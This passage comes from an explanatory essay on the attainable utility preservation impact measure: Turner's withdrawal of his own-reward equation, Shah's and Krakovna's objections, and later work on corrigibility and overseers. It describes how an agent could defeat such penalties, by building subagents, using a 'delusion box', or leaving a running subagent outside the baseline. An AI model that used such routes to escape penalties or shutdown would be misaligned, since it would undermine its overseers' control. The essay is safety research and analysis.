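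Armstrong's feeling is hard to weigh as evidence because nobody can check a reason that he can't state. For AUP, his point about self-restriction may be part of that reason. The machine that guards the agent's survival prospects, the robot that walks to the teleporter and the subagent with the one-turn delay all exploit a penalty defined by what the agent *could* do. If they are versions of one problem, replacing the auxiliary reward blocked some of them without solving the underlying problem, and Turner had fewer independent successes than he supposed.

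## How Turner came to withdraw the redesign, and his later judgement

Turner closed *Reframing Impact* with probabilities for its main claims. He gave a 25% chance that catastrophe avoidance has a simple closed-form solution, meaning an objective that would be safe to maximise, whether or not training would produce an agent that does so. He was more confident in the ideas behind his equations, giving 70% to the CCC and 85% to the claim that AUP-conceptual prevents catastrophe if the CCC is true. Multiplying these gives about a 60% chance that the informal idea is right. If any simple solution would have to implement that idea, the chance that a solution exists, given that the idea is right, is about 42%.

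He also assigned a 65% probability to the claim that, for a superhuman agent, penalizing gains in its own attainable utility is better than penalizing gains in other attainable utilities. This only compares two penalties, so he could believe it without thinking either was safe. He was more hopeful about agents less capable than people, assigning a 65% probability to the claim that some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for an extremely wide class of real tasks.

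### Doubts that a working measure would help

Turner wrote that he was not "that excited about actually using impact measures" to restrain advanced AI. He had listed most of his reasons in 2019, before Armstrong published the teleporter example, when he asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about this work. He noted that a pessimist might think the problem is intractable, or that even a full solution wouldn't be useful. Subagents are a reason to think the problem is intractable, whereas the reasons Turner repeated in 2020 are mostly about usefulness.

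One reason is competition. Safety measures take computing power and time, and Turner's own procedure of starting with a strong penalty and weakening it slowly would lengthen training. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to start with a weaker penalty. Turner also thought impact measures would matter most in a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it. In that world, the first developer to weaken the penalty too far, or drop it, could cause the catastrophe that everyone else had avoided.

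He also cited a concern raised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects things to go wrong gradually, as AI makes the world change faster and people understand less of it. Limiting the impact of any single agent doesn't obviously prevent this. People in that situation would want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and Christiano doubted that "low impact" distinguishes this help from the changes they fear.

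All of these concerns would remain even if someone proved that no agent could build a subagent without incurring a penalty. Turner argued that the research was worth continuing because it made people less confused. He wrote that trying to repair AUP shows how incentives to seek power return even when the designer is trying to exclude them in the right way. By that standard, Armstrong's counterexamples were useful even if no one ever repaired the equation.

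### Shah on what the auxiliary rewards had measured

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also worked with Turner on the theory of power-seeking, objected to the redesign itself. He considered an agent that plans perfectly in a deterministic world. The agent knows from the start how much of $R$ it will collect, so that expectation stays the same as it follows its best plan. If power means expected success at $R$, the agent's power never changes.

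Auxiliary rewards avoid this difficulty because the agent isn't following the best plan for them. A paperclip maker's prospects for paperclips may be settled in advance, but its ability to calculate digits of pi still changes when it acquires computers. Shah thought this made auxiliary rewards a good proxy for power, one that would fail only in very strange circumstances or when an agent actively looked for gaps in it, as in the subagent constructions. He didn't consider the proxy safe for a superintelligence, but thought it could be useful elsewhere.

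Own-reward AUP gives up most of this benefit. The penalty in equation 5 comes only from comparing what the agent expects with what it would expect after idling, and Shah thought the effect of such a comparison would depend heavily on the environment. He summed up the redesign as "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R". He thought it resembled satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough result, or quantilization, where it picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best. He preferred either of those because they are simpler.

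Turner answered that AUP-conceptual penalizes gains in power as people ordinarily understand them, so it doesn't matter that a perfect planner's expectations never change. Gaining a lot of money would still count as a gain in power. Shah replied that on those terms "be nice" and "do what I mean" are conceptual solutions too, though he granted that power looks easier than niceness to define without reference to humans. After further private discussion, Turner clarified that he was defending only the concept. He thought its correctness should make people only mildly more confident that an implementation would work for a superintelligence.

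Shah also doubted that the concept made sense. He thought that optimizing for something over time largely consists of putting oneself in a better position to get it later, so he couldn't see what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to get it. Turner replied that an employer can tell a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also distinguished making ten paperclips a day from making ten a day while controlling a conglomerate that could make millions.

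Shah pointed out that the instruction works because the employer has named the forbidden acts, and that even then the instruction is unclear. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier whose product has fewer defects. Turner called these good questions. He still had an intuition that the idea had some merit, and said he would either write more about it or think more "and then explain why I agree with you".

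The analogy shows that people can recognise some gains in power without a formula, but an equation has to determine what counts as a gain in every case Shah listed, including cases the designer never thought of.

### Krakovna on doing nothing or doing everything

Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, said she was "puzzled and disappointed" that the series ended with own-reward AUP. She expected it to make an agent either do nothing or simply optimise $R$, depending on $\lambda$, because the task and the penalty directly oppose each other.

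A simplified calculation illustrates the problem. Let $D$ be the divisor in equation 5, the cost of idling for one turn, and suppose an action earns nothing now but improves the agent's future prospects by $g$. The improvement is worth $\gamma g$ and the penalty is $\lambda g/D$, so the net benefit is

$$g\left(\gamma - \frac{\lambda}{D}\right).$$

$D$ is the same for every action the agent could take on that turn. If $\lambda$ is below $\gamma D$, the agent does best by choosing the largest $g$ available, and if $\lambda$ is above it, by idling. No value of $\lambda$ makes a moderate $g$ the best choice. This calculation leaves out immediate rewards and later penalties, which could favour a moderate plan, so it doesn't prove Krakovna's point. But if real tasks behave at all like this, lowering $\lambda$ slowly is dangerous. The agent would do nothing until $\lambda$ fell below $\gamma D$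 and would then take the most powerful plan it had, even without a subagent.

Krakovna proposed a test along these lines, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would have to show that the agent can choose the first option, and doesn't just switch between the other two as the penalty changes. She wanted the environment to exclude subagents so that it would test only power-seeking. Own-reward AUP had been tested only in the off-switch gridworld, which she considered far from sufficient.

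Her other main objection concerned harm that brings the agent no power. A penalty on losses across random auxiliary rewards discourages an agent from breaking things, which own-reward AUP can't do even in principle. She imagined an AI system that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and kills most life on Earth, the system may be no better at designing viruses than before. Own-reward AUP would penalize it for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Krakovna took this as a reason to doubt the CCC as well, since many global catastrophes people worry about don't involve anyone taking over the world.

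Turner agreed that own-reward AUP would do badly at avoiding ordinary side effects and called it "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, where he thought power-seeking might be the main danger. Random auxiliary rewards would not work for such agents, because an agent could defeat them with what he called a delusion box, a device like the machine that holds the agent's survival prospects constant. He referred Krakovna to Armstrong's posts on subagents for the same problem.

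The subagent problem therefore explains why Turner accepted the drawbacks of the redesign. He believed a superintelligence would defeat the penalty that Krakovna and Shah were defending. But he conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his "preliminary equations" didn't work as well as hoped. He thought the equations closed some loopholes and exposed the main difficulties in penalizing power. He thought going back to random rewards or changing the baseline might overcome those difficulties, but he wasn't sure. He remained "slightly more optimistic" about own-reward approaches for superintelligence.

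### "Equation 5 isn't it"

That preference lasted less than a year. In January 2021 a reader asked how an agent under equations 3 to 5 could be superhuman, or even useful. A paperclip maker has to move its arm towards some wire before it can make a paperclip. That movement brings no immediate reward and improves the agent's prospects, so the equations penalize it.

The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose making a paperclip takes five moves and earns a reward of 1 on the last, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Each of the first four moves incurs a penalty of about $1.01\lambda$, so the agent makes the paperclip only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.24. If the paperclip takes 50 moves, $\lambda$ has to be below about 0.016. A designer who wants the longer task done must make the penalty about fifteen times weaker, even though the task is no more dangerous.

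Turner replied that he had meant the agent to carry out plans with roughly its current resources and be penalized heavily only for gaining more. He compared this to a walker who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The equations didn't fully capture this intention, and he doubted that anything simple would. He agreed that equation 5 penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, called this weird, and said that several other commenters shared the concern.

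Turner then withdrew the redesign. Over the past year he had come to think that penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was worse than penalizing the average gain across many attainable utilities, because penalizing the average led to "more sensible incentives". This reversed his earlier comparison, to which he had given 65%. He still thought there might be a good way to penalize an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but he wrote that "Equation 5 isn't it".

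The average gives better incentives. Reaching for wire does little for an agent's ability to achieve a hundred unrelated goals, so ordinary work like this incurs only a small penalty, while seizing a data centre helps with most of those goals and incurs a larger one. However, the average belongs to the older family of penalties, which Armstrong's first construction defeats. Turner withdrew equation 5 because it penalizes useful work, and he didn't claim that the older family had become safe against subagents.

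The same reader raised a case that shows a possible drawback of the return. An agent might release self-replicating machines that turn the world into paperclips, and give up all control over them. The machines would not increase the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and might reduce it. A penalty on the average gain in that ability would miss the release, although a penalty that also counted losses might not. Own-reward AUP does count the release if it improves the agent's prospects for paperclips, which was the advantage Turner had wanted from it.

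### From a better equation to a different question

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner distinguished a practical use for impact measures, such as keeping a robot from breaking things, from the ambitious hope of making a powerful system safe without giving it exactly the right objective. He was no longer as excited about that hope. He compared an impact measure to a knob that sets how much impact a system may have, and expected competing firms to turn it up too far even if the measure worked perfectly.

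He also said that impact measures don't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers chose. An agent that has learned some other goal has no reason to respect a penalty in the objective it was supposed to learn. He considered inner alignment more pressing than choosing the objective.

Turner was "leaning against" there being a clean way to stop power-seeking within the framework of utility maximisation. He left open the possibility of a measure that would penalize an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal but not for simply making widgets, which equation 5 had failed to do. He mentioned subagents only when defining one kind of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. This kind requires that people be able to switch off the agent and perhaps any subagents it has made. He thought AUP helped with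 this in some settings but wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

Filan also brought up an example of Krakovna's that bears on subagents more closely than either speaker remarked. An agent opens the door of a house to go out, and the wind will then blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes part of what happens if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would change that outcome and incur a penalty, so the agent leaves it open. A running subagent is like the wind in this example, because whatever it does is part of the baseline.

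Turner had valued the stepwise baseline partly because it accounts for how people respond to the agent's actions, but he acknowledged that it can't distinguish those responses from wind. He suspected that attempts to separate them would be messy and exploitable, and he said he still didn't understand what makes a no-op a good standard of comparison. In 2020 he had hoped that how to measure inaction was just one more design choice to improve.

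In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner investigated whether people could build smart agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own, without first solving the whole alignment problem. He demonstrated AUP there in gridworlds and Game of Life environments.

Turner's later objection is more fundamental than the doubts he raised in the interview. In a note now at the top of his posts on impact measures, he warns that they treat reward functions as specifying goals, which he considers a misconception. He came to think that reward strengthens or weakens patterns of behaviour during training, and that the resulting system need not want reward or try to maximise it. If so, adding a penalty for power to the reward doesn't give a system the goal of avoiding power.

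This limits the subagent argument, because Armstrong's builder and Turner's reply both assume an agent that maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and finds any loophole that helps. A trained system might never look for the loophole, but it might also ignore the penalty. The argument still applies directly to systems that choose actions by calculating an explicit score, as the planning agents in the 2019 experiments did.

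### Later work and the baseline problem

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies an AUP-style penalty in this way. A main system proposes actions, several overseers score each one, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty operates when the system selects an action, so the system doesn't need to be trained to care about it. In a modified version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them.

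The method raises $\lambda$ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. This guarantee requires that sufficiently cautious settings eventually stop the harm, and at those settings the agent always takes the baseline action. A subagent that was already running could break this requirement, because it would keep acting while its builder did nothing. Overseers have an advantage over the 2019 formula, because an overseer that recognised the launch of a new agent could score that launch as dangerous without having to infer the danger from what the builder could achieve.

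*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) directly addresses the creation of agents. Its method is meant to make an agent accept changes to its goal, and to ensure that any agents it creates, and any they create in turn, do the same. It penalizes creating agents that lack this property. The paper leaves open which actions count as creating an agent, but suggests that for now designers could count training a neural network on a goal that resists correction. This rule might miss Armstrong's builder, which assembles a robot from spare parts and gives it a fixed program, possibly without training a network. Armstrong's boulder example raised the same difficulty in defining the creation of an agent in 2020.

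*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for its original purpose, penalizing side effects, partly because the baseline never penalizes inaction. A finished subagent exploits this same property. Nobody appears to have published a test of AUP in Armstrong's subagent gridworlds, although Krakovna said in 2020 that he was working on implementing them.

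Some of the current pessimism has a more practical source. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures, including attainable utility, work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the state of the world to be observable. An advanced agent acts in settings that nobody can observe completely, which would limit the 2019 penalty even if its agent could never build a subagent.
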